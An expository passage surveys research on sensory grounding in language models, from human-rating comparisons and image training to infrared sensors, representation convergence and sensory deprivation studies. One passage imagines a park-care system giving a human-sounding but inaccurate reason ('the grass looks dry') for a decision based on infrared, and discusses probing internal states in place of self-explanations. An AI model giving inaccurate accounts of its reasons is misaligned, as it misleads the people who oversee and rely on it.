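|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
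| Pasta | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Noodles | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Roses | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

On each sense separately, the model's ratings put the three words in the same order as people's ratings do, so every rank correlation is 1. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how close the words are to each other. It treats each word's ratings as the coordinates of a point, measures the distance between every two points, then ranks the distances and correlates the model's ranks with people's. For people, pasta and noodles are √((3−2)² + (4−3)² + (4−5)²) ≈ 1.7 apart, pasta and roses 4.6, and noodles and roses 6.2. For the model, the same three distances are 3.0, 1.7 and 4.7. The model's ratings place pasta closer to roses than to noodles, while people's place it closer to noodles, so the correlation is only 0.5.

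In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used both methods on about 4,442 English words. One set of human ratings, from 829 people, covers seven qualities not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture something is. The other, from 3,500 people, covers how strongly people experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal condition, and through actions of five parts of the body.

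The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the ratings for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
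| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

All the sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4. Representational similarity analysis gave similar results, but the two OpenAI models differed between the senses and movement. Their match with people was only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensory qualities, but dropped sharply on movement. The two Google models matched people much less closely on both the senses and movement than on the non-sensory qualities.

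Training on images seemed to help most with ratings closely tied to vision. Qihui Xu and colleagues worked out how closely each rating is tied to vision in people, and compared this with how much better GPT-4 matched people than GPT-3.5 did. The link to vision explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement, and about 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. The benefits extended to how easy a thing is to picture and to touch, which makes sense because people can learn a shape by looking or by feeling.

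But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and the companies do not disclose enough to separate their effects. Another result in the same paper also fits poorly with the explanation. The researchers ran the ratings on DeepSeek-V3, and it did about as well as GPT-4. They present this as further evidence that language models struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its score suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level on these ratings without images. The four main models are also old. The OpenAI ratings date from 2023, and the Gemini version was 1.0 Pro.

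The ratings measure what the models have learned about human sensory experience, not any experience of their own. The researchers first asked how strongly the models experience things through the senses, but the models answered that they had no body. The researchers then asked how strongly human beings experience those things instead.

In a later study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) improved a model's sensory ratings without giving it a new sensor. They started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than no relation. They then trained it further on human ratings, which gave it only more information about what people say. Its score on representational similarity analysis rose from 0.192 to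 0.724 on words it had not been trained on. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577. When they trained the model on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format, its ratings improved much less, and on five of the eleven senses and body parts they did not improve at all. If the model had gained a better grasp of sound or touch, its ratings should have improved whatever form the training took. It seems more likely that it had learned how people fill in the rating scale. A model's ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether it needs senses or already has something equivalent.

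### Listing properties freely

A person who hears the word "justice" may think of a courtroom, or of the anger that an unfair verdict provokes. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that such scenes and feelings are part of what abstract words mean. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested whether 21 recent models respond to abstract words as people do. They asked each model for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social life, and associations with other words. For each noun, they then compared how often each group appeared in the models' answers and in people's answers.

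The best model reached a correlation of 0.375, against an estimated ceiling of 0.974 for agreement between two panels of people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different set of groups, no model exceeded 0.37, against a human ceiling of about 0.91. The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

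Image input did not close the gap. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images, scored between 0.256 and 0.301 in the first experiment. The two best scores came from text-only models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B. Images may be of little help on this test because abstract concepts such as justice can't be photographed. Still, the results show that a leading assistant with image input can describe abstract concepts in a way that few people would.

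The ceiling probably makes the gap look larger than it is. It comes from comparing the average answers of whole panels, and one person's list would match a panel's average far less well. The researchers ran each model ten times, which is arguably closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people. The shortage of feelings in the models' answers might also come from their training as informative assistants and have little to do with lacking a body. The problem is also not confined to abstract words, as Chlapanis and colleagues suggest. The models did better on a set of 119 concrete words, but their best correlation was 0.53, against a ceiling above 0.9.

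The results were very different when the question named the quality of interest. In another experiment, the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including colour, sound, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling as about 0.89 in their main text and about 0.78 in an appendix. By the second figure, the best model is practically at human level. The models evidently have the information but do not produce it unprompted. Similarly, the blind participants could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them.

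Larger models in the same family did far better than smaller ones on the sensory qualities, but movement was again the exception. Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09 on the sensory qualities at 4 billion parameters and 0.70 at 27 billion. On movement, scores showed no such trend, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. Qihui Xu and colleagues had suggested two possible reasons for the weakness they found in 2023. People may rarely write down how an action feels to perform, or a learner may need a body to grasp it. The newer results don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that more of the same text will be enough.

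### Whether images make a model think better

Chalmers has suggested that images add little to a model's performance on written tasks once the model has the same information in words. The fairest test would compare two models that are identical except that one was also trained on images. Comparisons between products such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fall far short of this, but some recent work comes closer.

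Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with versions of the same models further trained on images and text. The models with image training often did better on text-only questions that depend on taxonomic knowledge, such as the fact that a crow is a bird. But when the researchers tested the knowledge itself, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of model. The extra training seems to have improved how the models used knowledge they already had.

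If pictures caused that improvement, it would count against a strict version of Chalmers's claim, because sensory input would have made a model better at a purely verbal task. But the improvement may have come from extra text alone, since image training normally adds a good deal of it, such as captions and questions about the pictures. Training a version of the model on the same captions and questions, with written descriptions in place of the pictures, would help to settle this.

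Chlapanis and colleagues also tested some near-matches, although they did not analyse them as such. Qwen3 is a family of text-only models from Alibaba, and Qwen3-VL is its counterpart with image input. The table gives correlations with people's answers for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Text only, 4B | With images, 4B | Text only, 8B | With images, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
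| Listing properties, 293 abstract nouns | 0.314 | 0.295 | 0.373 | 0.273 |
| Listing properties, 236 abstract words | 0.218 | 0.186 | 0.317 | 0.224 |
| Listing properties, 119 concrete words | 0.316 | 0.352 | 0.417 | 0.420 |
| Rating sensory qualities | 0.321 | 0.192 | 0.807 | 0.300 |
| Rating movement | 0.540 | 0.539 | 0.375 | 0.557 |

The models with image input were less like people on abstract words, and about equal or slightly better on concrete ones. The oddest result is the drop in the sensory ratings, from 0.807 to 0.300. Image input seems unlikely to make a model so much worse at judging whether a word has to do with colour or sound. The two families also differ in their later training, which is a more likely cause. These pairs show that any general benefit from images is small enough for other differences between the models to outweigh it, but they do not show that images do harm.

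Work on very small models supports the same conclusion. The BabyLM competition challenges researchers to train models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, and some entrants add images. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that entries with images have mostly failed to beat the organisers' standard models. Image training has sometimes made a model's language worse, because later training on simple, repetitive captions can erase part of what the model learned from richer text. But the same paper notes that most tests of small models concern grammar, which images should not be expected to teach. Such tests would not detect an improvement in a model's understanding of word meaning.

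In tests of word meaning, whether images help seems to depend on how much text a model has learned from. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas trained models with and without images in *Visual grounding helps learn word meanings in low-data regimes* (2024), and found that images helped almost only when text was scarce. This fits with how children learn words, since they hear far less language than models get and can usually see what people are talking about. It may also explain why images do so little for large models' performance on written tasks, since a model that has read trillions of words has already come across most of what it could learn about dogs in general from an ordinary photograph.

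Images and text overlap as sources of information. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) studied DINOv3, a family of vision models that Meta trained on images without captions or labels. Given pictures of written words, the two largest versions represented words with related meanings similarly, even after the researchers allowed for similar spelling. The difference between the representations of a country's name and its capital's name was also fairly constant across pairs, as it is in models trained on text. The models probably learned this from writing on signs, packets and maps in photographs. So a model that trains on pictures gets extra language along with the extra vision, which makes it even harder to hold the information equal.

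The evidence so far supports Chalmers on written tasks, at least for models trained on plenty of text. It does not show whether better sensors would improve thinking about problems that people seldom write about, such as how to move through a cluttered room.

### How a model comes to link words with what it sees

A picture can give a model general knowledge about horses. It can also show the model that a horse is in front of the camera now, which training text cannot do. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model learns to use such information.

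The researchers began with transcripts of adults talking with small children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. An untrained model therefore started with no more connection between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech than between "book" and "train". The researchers then trained small models to predict the next word in these transcripts, without marking which codes belonged to the same word.

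To see whether a model had found the connection, they measured surprisal, which is −log P(word), where P is the probability that the model gives to the word. An unexpected word has high surprisal. They compared a context in which a child asks for a new book and then says "I love this" with a context in which the child asks for a new toy. If the model has linked the two codes, the spoken word "book" should be less surprising after the first. Their measure of grounding for a word is the average of

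log [ P(word | matching scene) / P(word | different scene) ]

over ten contexts and 99 alternative objects. They calculated it for 100 common nouns. It stays near zero if the scene makes no difference, and rises as the model comes to rely on the scene.

In Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, the gain rose steadily during training. Early on, it was largest for words whose two codes had often appeared near each other in the training text. Later this relationship weakened while the gains kept growing, so counting how often the codes appeared together cannot explain all of what the models learned. An older type of network, the LSTM, never learned the connection between the two codes. An LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running summary and cannot look back at a particular earlier item.

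Transformers can use earlier parts of their input through components called attention heads. The researchers found heads in the middle layers, which they call aggregate heads, that carried information from the object in the scene to the point just before the spoken word. To test whether a trained model relied on these heads, they switched them off, and average surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. When they switched off the same number of other heads at random, it was 4.76.

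In this first experiment the "scene" consisted of words, so the model was connecting one set of symbols to another, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore repeated it with photographs and conversations about them. For the mismatched case, they used an image generator to paint over the relevant object. The effect was smaller but still clear. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it only to 8.11. The image features came from a vision model trained without captions, which was meant to keep language out of the visual input. DINOv3, a later model in the same series, was found to have learned word meanings from pictures, which makes that separation a little less certain.

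Shuyu Wu and colleagues argue that this comes closer to what Harnad wanted than earlier evidence did, because the object in the picture causally affects which word the model produces. The claim is fair for their small models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that takes images, they found heads that seem to behave the same way, but did not test them systematically. Even so, in studies that Xie and Alanwar cite, models with image input often answered questions about a picture without using it, and models with sound input answered questions about a speaker's voice from the transcript.

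## How sensors beyond the human range would change what a system understands

Most multimodal models learn from photographs, which show roughly what a person standing beside the camera would have seen. Ordinary cameras record only visible light, with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres. Ramidi and Scharp point out that audio equipment follows human limits too, since engineers chose its sampling rates to suit human ears. Other sensors detect things people cannot perceive, such as infrared light, radio waves or the Earth's magnetic field. A system with such sensors might understand the world differently from people, or it might reach much the same understanding from different evidence.

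### The umwelt and the bat

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "umwelt" to mean the part of the world that an animal's senses pick out. His best-known example is a tick, which waits on a twig and responds to little besides the smell of a mammal's skin, its warmth and the feel of its hair. The colours of the meadow around the tick are not part of its umwelt. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models. It adds the example of a bat, which senses its surroundings through echoes, and notes that the umwelten of different species may overlap only a little.

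In his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even a complete scientific account of echolocation would not reveal what echolocating is like for the bat. He concluded that there seem to be facts that no statement in a human language can express.

Uexküll's idea raises the question of whether a system with unusual sensors would sort the world differently. Experimenters can test this by changing something in the surroundings and checking whether the system responds. Nagel's essay raises a different question, whether the system's experience, if it has any, would be inaccessible to humans. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. A cheap infrared detector separates things that look identical to people, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences.

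In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the idea that facts about an exotic mind's experience could be forever out of reach. He relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a word for a purely private sensation would have no use, because nobody could check whether a speaker had applied it correctly. On this view, talk about consciousness gets its meaning from what is public, such as bodies, brains and behaviour. People would come to treat an unfamiliar being as conscious, or not, by living alongside it and getting to know it.

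Koepke and colleagues quote Wittgenstein to make a more pessimistic point, that people could not understand a lion even if it talked, because its goals and perceived world are so unlike theirs. The two uses of Wittgenstein are compatible. If understanding grows out of a shared life, a system whose sensors and activities have little in common with ours would be hard to understand, but more contact would help. Nagel's defenders can reply that echolocation either feels like something to the bat or doesn't, whether or not anyone can check. Research on artificial sensors has no bearing on that dispute, but it can show a good deal about which distinctions a system is able to make.

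### Telling living grass from green paint

Researchers who map plants from satellites use a simple calculation called the vegetation index. Living leaves absorb most red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of what people can see. The index compares the two:

(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

The reflectances below are illustrative. Each is the light that comes back from a surface, as a share of full sunlight.

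| Surface | Near-infrared | Red | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living grass in sunlight | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Living grass in shade | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.82 |
| Green-painted surface | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Blue-painted surface | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Grass and green paint can look the same colour to a person, but their index values are far apart. Dividing by the sum cancels out overall brightness, so the grass gets the same value in shade as in sunlight. The last row shows that a sensor with only these two bands can't separate blue paint from green paint, which most people do at a glance. Different sensors can therefore remove distinctions that people find obvious, as well as add detail to a human view of the world.

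People can understand all of this, since they invented the index and can calculate it with a pencil. But they calculate it only when they have a reason to, whereas a system that received near-infrared light in every image could use the index to sort every scene. If other sensors follow the pattern that Qihui Xu and colleagues found for image training, the benefit would be greatest for concepts closely tied to the new sensor.

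A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Ramidi and Scharp retell, helps explain why such a system's concepts might seem strange. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Grue" sounds artificial because its definition needs an "or". Yet someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need an "or" to define "green" as whatever is grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed by then. How simple a concept looks depends on the concepts a thinker starts with. English speakers need a formula to express the difference between grass and paint in near-infrared light, while a system that began with infrared might find "green" awkward to define.

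### A sense for program code

An AI system could also sense something other than light, sound or touch. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a sensory modality for program code. He used "modality" to include the processing behind a sense as well as the sense organ. In human vision, this processing turns light into edges, surfaces and objects before a person starts to think about them. People have no equivalent for code, so a programmer reads it as text and has to work out by deliberate thought that, for example, a certain loop will never end. A modality for code would pick out such features automatically, much as vision picks out the edge of a table.

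Yudkowsky's proposal depends mostly on the processing that follows the sensor. Text-only models already receive code as strings of characters. Training gives them some ability to process it, but nobody designed that processing specially for code, and it is unclear how close it comes to what he had in mind. Bender and Koller's test with Java programs suggests that a code sense might also need access to what happens when a program runs. A coding assistant that runs a program and reads the result has this access. Yudkowsky offered a design idea without an experiment, so it remains a conjecture that a system with such a sense would form concepts of code that programmers lack.

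### What happens when people gain a sense

People have tried new sensory channels, with informative but limited results. In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back. A camera controlled the vibrations, so blind people who sat in the chair felt a coarse picture on their skin. This is sensory substitution, in which information that normally arrives through one sense arrives through another. With practice, users learned to recognise everyday objects. Users who moved the camera themselves came to report objects in front of them, while those who did not tended to report only a pattern on their backs. This supports distinguishing recorded images from a live sensor that a system can direct.

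The chair supplied information that sighted people already get, but a compass belt indicates north, which no human organ reliably detects. Peter König's group at the University of Osnabrück made a belt with a ring of small motors, of which only the one nearest north vibrates. In a trial the group published in 2005, four people wore the belt for six weeks, and two of them described a change in how they perceived space. In a later study, people who wore a belt for seven weeks also reported such changes.

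These reports come from a handful of people describing their own experience, so they are weak evidence that anyone acquired a new kind of sensation. They are better evidence that an adult brain can make everyday use of a signal that the body's own organs don't provide. The brain is flexible in other ways too. Ramidi and Scharp cite research showing that blind people reading Braille by touch use brain areas that normally handle vision.

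But the belt's wearers already had the concept of north, and the belt only made the direction available all the time without effort. They also had human brains and a lifetime of ordinary perception to connect the belt's signal to. An AI system that learned from unusual sensors from the start would have neither, so the human evidence can't show whether its concepts would resemble ours.

### Why different data might lead to the same concepts

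Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are coming to represent the world in the same way. Photographs and text are both partial records of the same events, so on this hypothesis a network that got good enough at predicting either would form the same representation of those events. If this holds for every kind of sensor, a system trained only on infrared light or echoes would eventually have concepts much like those of a system trained on photographs.

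"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why AI models' representations may become more alike as the models improve. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that do more have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

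To measure agreement, researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other items that each model represented most similarly to that item. If three of the ten appear on both lists, the item scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across items. A score of 1 means the lists always match. With 1,024 items, chance alone would give about 0.01.

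More capable language models agreed better with vision models, but the highest scores reached only 0.16. At that score, which is about sixteen times chance, the two models typically share fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot still to explain.

They also give a mathematical argument, for networks that learn by working out which observations tend to occur close together. Let P(a) be how often event a occurs, and P(a, b) how often a and b occur together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity between the network's representations of a and b comes to equal, up to a constant,

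log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This number is high for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. It depends on the events, not the sensor, so any two such networks should arrive at the same pattern of similarities. The proof assumes that each event produces exactly one sensor reading and each reading comes from exactly one event.

Sensors outside the human range break this assumption. In an invented example, living grass, artificial turf and cows each appear in 10% of scenes, and grass and turf never appear together. Cows appear with grass in 5% of scenes and with turf in 0.1%. For a system that can tell grass from turf, the formula gives log(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.6 for grass and cows, and log(0.001/0.01) ≈ −2.3 for turf and cows. A system that receives only the colour would have a single category, "green ground", found in 20% of scenes. Its value with cows would be log(0.051/0.02)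 ≈ 0.9, and more training on the same data could not recover the two separate values.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot converge fully if they have fundamentally different information. They suggest that how closely two models can agree is limited by how much information their inputs share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as this would predict. They also warn that developers often try to make AI think like humans, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

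With these limits, the hypothesis makes a moderate claim about unusual sensors: concepts should match where different sensors pick up the same facts. In 1688, the philosopher William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart just by looking. Huh and colleagues cite a study of children in this position, who soon learned to do so. A cube's corners can be both seen and felt, so sight and touch pick up the same fact about its shape.

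### How much agreement survives closer tests

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a network's size can inflate measures of agreement. Networks that use more numbers in each representation score higher on some measures even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the score each time, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced.

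Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. The correlation between its scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As models improve, they seem to agree more about which things are close to each other, but not about the distances or the overall arrangement. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

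Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the nearest neighbours agree in much detail. A collection of only 1,024 pictures may contain nothing very similar to a photograph of a particular car, so both models may match it to the same loosely related items. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With better matches available, the vision model's matches may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be captions that name the same make of car. Both sets of matches are reasonable, but they rarely overlap. But models trained on the same kind of data still agreed as the collection grew.

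The larger test was also much stricter, because the ten closest items out of 15 million are a far narrower group than the ten closest out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues let each list grow to 1% of the collection, agreement between text and images held steady. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently, which Koepke and colleagues describe as overlapping umwelten. They suspect that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is just as coarse, since those tests also used 1,024 items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute part of the dispute to some criteria for agreement being stricter than others.

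### Galaxies in infrared light

Pictures and captions both come from the human range, so they can't show what happens with other sensors. Astronomy provides a better test. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared models' representations of the same galaxies in optical images (mostly visible light), in infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and in spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength. They then used simple predictors, called linear probes, to estimate each galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift from the representations. Redshift measures how much a galaxy's light has stretched on its way here, which is a guide to the galaxy's distance.

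Larger models generally gave better estimates, and models that did well on optical images also did well on infrared ones. In most model families, the models that gave better estimates also agreed more about which galaxies resemble each other. This was true even between images and spectra, which look almost nothing alike. Borrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are learning facts about the galaxies themselves.

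The result is striking, but it does not show how a system trained on infrared from the start would think. Developers had trained most of these models on ordinary photographs or text, and only the model for spectra had learned from a different kind of input. The researchers also converted the infrared images to red, green and blue, the format the models accept.

The trend also had exceptions. In the DINOv3 family of vision models, agreement more often fell than rose with size. The larger versions of PaliGemma, which handles images and text, have a bigger language component but the same vision component. The largest recovered less about the galaxies than the smaller ones did, so the extra language capacity did not make up for the fixed vision capacity.

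A newer study, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), shares three authors with *The Platonic Universe* and used a harder test. It examined 36 models and made 139 comparisons between sky surveys. In every comparison, the representations matched better than chance on which galaxies are neighbours. The researchers then fitted a redshift predictor to the representations from one survey and applied it, unchanged, to those from another. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

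| Redshift predictions, optical and infrared surveys | R² |
|---|---|
| Same survey, mean | 0.503 |
| Different survey, median | −1.43 |
| Different survey, mean | −2.98 |

Every transfer between the two surveys scored below zero, so guessing the average would have been more accurate than using the predictor. Strong agreement about neighbours did not make transfer more successful.

Two representations can agree closely and still not be interchangeable, because they can put the same galaxies side by side while redshift corresponds to a different direction in each. Two maps of a town differ in this way if one has north at the top and the other is turned on its side. The same houses are next to each other on both maps, but the rule "higher on the page means further north" works on only one of them.

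Two maps with the same layout but different orientations can be aligned using a few shared landmarks. Duraphe and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining on data from a new survey improved transfer, so translation between sensors may still be possible, but their result shows that it takes extra work even when objects have the same neighbours in both representations. The failure can't be attributed to wavelength alone, because the surveys also differ in sharpness, sensitivity and processing.

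Evidence from Earth-observing sensors is thinner. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of poverty that compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions a language model wrote from memory. After the researchers fitted a translation between the two sets of representations, the median similarity was about 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from images alone had an R² of about 0.63, and adding the text raised it to about 0.77, so the text must have contained something the model had not extracted from the images. The study is weak evidence about infrared in particular, since roofs and roads in visible light could explain the similarity.

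Ramidi and Scharp also report that a program given only the chemical features of a substance could predict moderately well which words people use for its smell, such as "citrus" or "woody". It scored 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A machine with a chemical sensor would therefore have some reason to group substances as people do, but could still group them quite differently.

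None of these studies trained comparable models from scratch on human and non-human senses and then compared their concepts. To get closer to this comparison, Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a simulated world whose contents the researchers know and generating several kinds of data from it. One model could then learn only from simulated infrared and another only from simulated visible light.

### Concepts without words, and following a system's reasons

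The lack of a human word is a small obstacle, because people can name things they can't sense, such as X-rays and magnetic fields. "Vegetation index" likewise names a distinction that no human eye makes. Patterns with no short description in any terms people use would be harder to deal with. Networks can find such patterns even in ordinary images. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with high accuracy, although eye specialists knew of no visible sign that would let them do the same. Unusual sensors would probably make such cases more common, because people would have no experience of the raw data.

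People may still be able to learn some of these concepts from examples. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned by playing against itself, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions. But they had spent their lives playing chess, and nobody has that kind of familiarity with radio waves or infrared spectra.

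How well people could follow such a system's reasons would depend on how much its concepts overlap with theirs. The evidence for convergence suggests that people and the system would often agree about broad categories, such as grass, cars and galaxies, but reasons tend to depend on finer distinctions. Suppose a system looking after a park waters a lawn because the grass is reflecting less near-infrared light, though it looks healthy to people. If the system learned to explain itself from human writing, it might say that the grass looks dry. A visitor would think this was false, even though the decision was a sensible response to something the visitor couldn't see.

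Researchers could try to read the system's internal states with probes, like those in the galaxy studies, instead of relying on its own explanations. But the failed redshift predictions suggest that a probe that works when a model receives ordinary images might give badly wrong readings when the same model receives infrared ones, even if the model groups things the same way in both cases. Researchers would have to recalibrate the probe with examples from the new sensor. To label those examples, they would need an independent way of measuring what the probe is meant to detect.

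Systems that agree about what things are can still disagree about what follows from them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. It also found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on the similarity measure CKA, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from shared design. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA scores can be inflated, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if models that share a design and learn from human text can differ in their reasoning, a system with unusual sensors could reason differently from us even if its categories matched ours.

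People can test which readings a system's decision depends on, even if they lack the concept the system is using. They could take the readings for living grass, lower the near-infrared value from 0.50 to 0.08, keep the visible colours the same, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they know that near-infrared light mattered. This is practical for a sensor with a few bands, but some instruments record more than 200, and a decision might depend on a combination of them. With 200 bands, there are 19,900 pairs to test and even more combinations of three.

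## What happens when a mind built for senses loses them

Cutting off all of a system's sensors is a more drastic test than changing one of their readings. Psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began experiments in 1951 that came close to cutting off people's senses, and their volunteers hallucinated and became disoriented. Whether an artificial mind without input would do the same depends on what kind of mind it is, though many people still expect it to.

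### The McGill experiments

William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small, sound-damped room. A Macmillan textbook diagram, based on a 1957 article by Heron, shows the setup. A translucent visor let in light but no shapes. A U-shaped pillow and the noise of a fan and air conditioner masked other sounds, and cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch. The students stayed there 24 hours a day, apart from meals and trips to the bathroom. The experiment therefore removed variety and pattern rather than all sensation.

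Afterwards the students did worse on several mental tests. They said they had been unable to concentrate and had become confused about time and space. The best-known finding is the hallucinations. All 14 students who were asked about them had seen at least dots, lines or simple shapes. Eleven had seen patterns like wallpaper, seven had seen separate figures or objects, and three had seen whole scenes, such as squirrels marching across snow with sacks over their shoulders. Popular accounts focus on these scenes, although most of the students did not see any.

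According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, a press report from the period, one student felt pellets from a miniature rocket ship hit his arm, and two felt as if they had a second body lying next to them. Some students lasted six days and others left after one. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students came out, but headaches and difficulty studying continued for hours, sometimes for a full day.

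### How much was expectation

Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) suspected that some of these effects came from how researchers treated their volunteers. These experiments often involved psychiatric screening, a forbidding release form and a "panic button", all of which gave people reason to think something alarming might happen. Orne called such cues demand characteristics. He and Scheibe tested the effect of the cues alone by keeping them and leaving out the sensory deprivation.

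Twenty male students each spent four hours in a well-lit room with a desk, two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and some optional arithmetic. They could walk about and hear voices, cars and birdsong. For ten of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history, kept a tray labelled "Emergency Tray" in view and pointed out a red alarm button. The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes, who told them they were the control group for a sensory deprivation study. Both groups were told that hallucinations and disorientation were not unusual under the conditions and to report any.

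The first group did worse on 13 of 14 measures taken from earlier deprivation studies. Only six of the differences were statistically significant, and by a lenient standard, but the overall difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its students also reported more symptoms, such as the walls wavering or objects on the desk moving. One pressed the button, partly because of what he called "disorganization of senses".

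The study was very small, and the experimenter who judged the students' behaviour knew which group each belonged to. Its effects were also milder than the most striking ones at McGill, where students stayed for days. Orne and Scheibe said their data gave no evidence about what restricting the senses does. They showed that expectation can produce some of the reported effects, but not how much it contributed at McGill. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, a US Army report from the same era, Myers, Murphy and Smith found that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle affected many aspects of behaviour, but the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides the isolation.

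Later studies have tried to separate these causes. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes an experiment in which participants, who had been given a panic button, reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after 15 minutes in a deprivation chamber. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, compared a deprivation room with sitting alone in a secluded office, testing 18 people who were prone to hallucinations and 18 who were not. Perceptual distortions rose slightly in the office and more in the deprivation room, so being alone explains only part of the effect.

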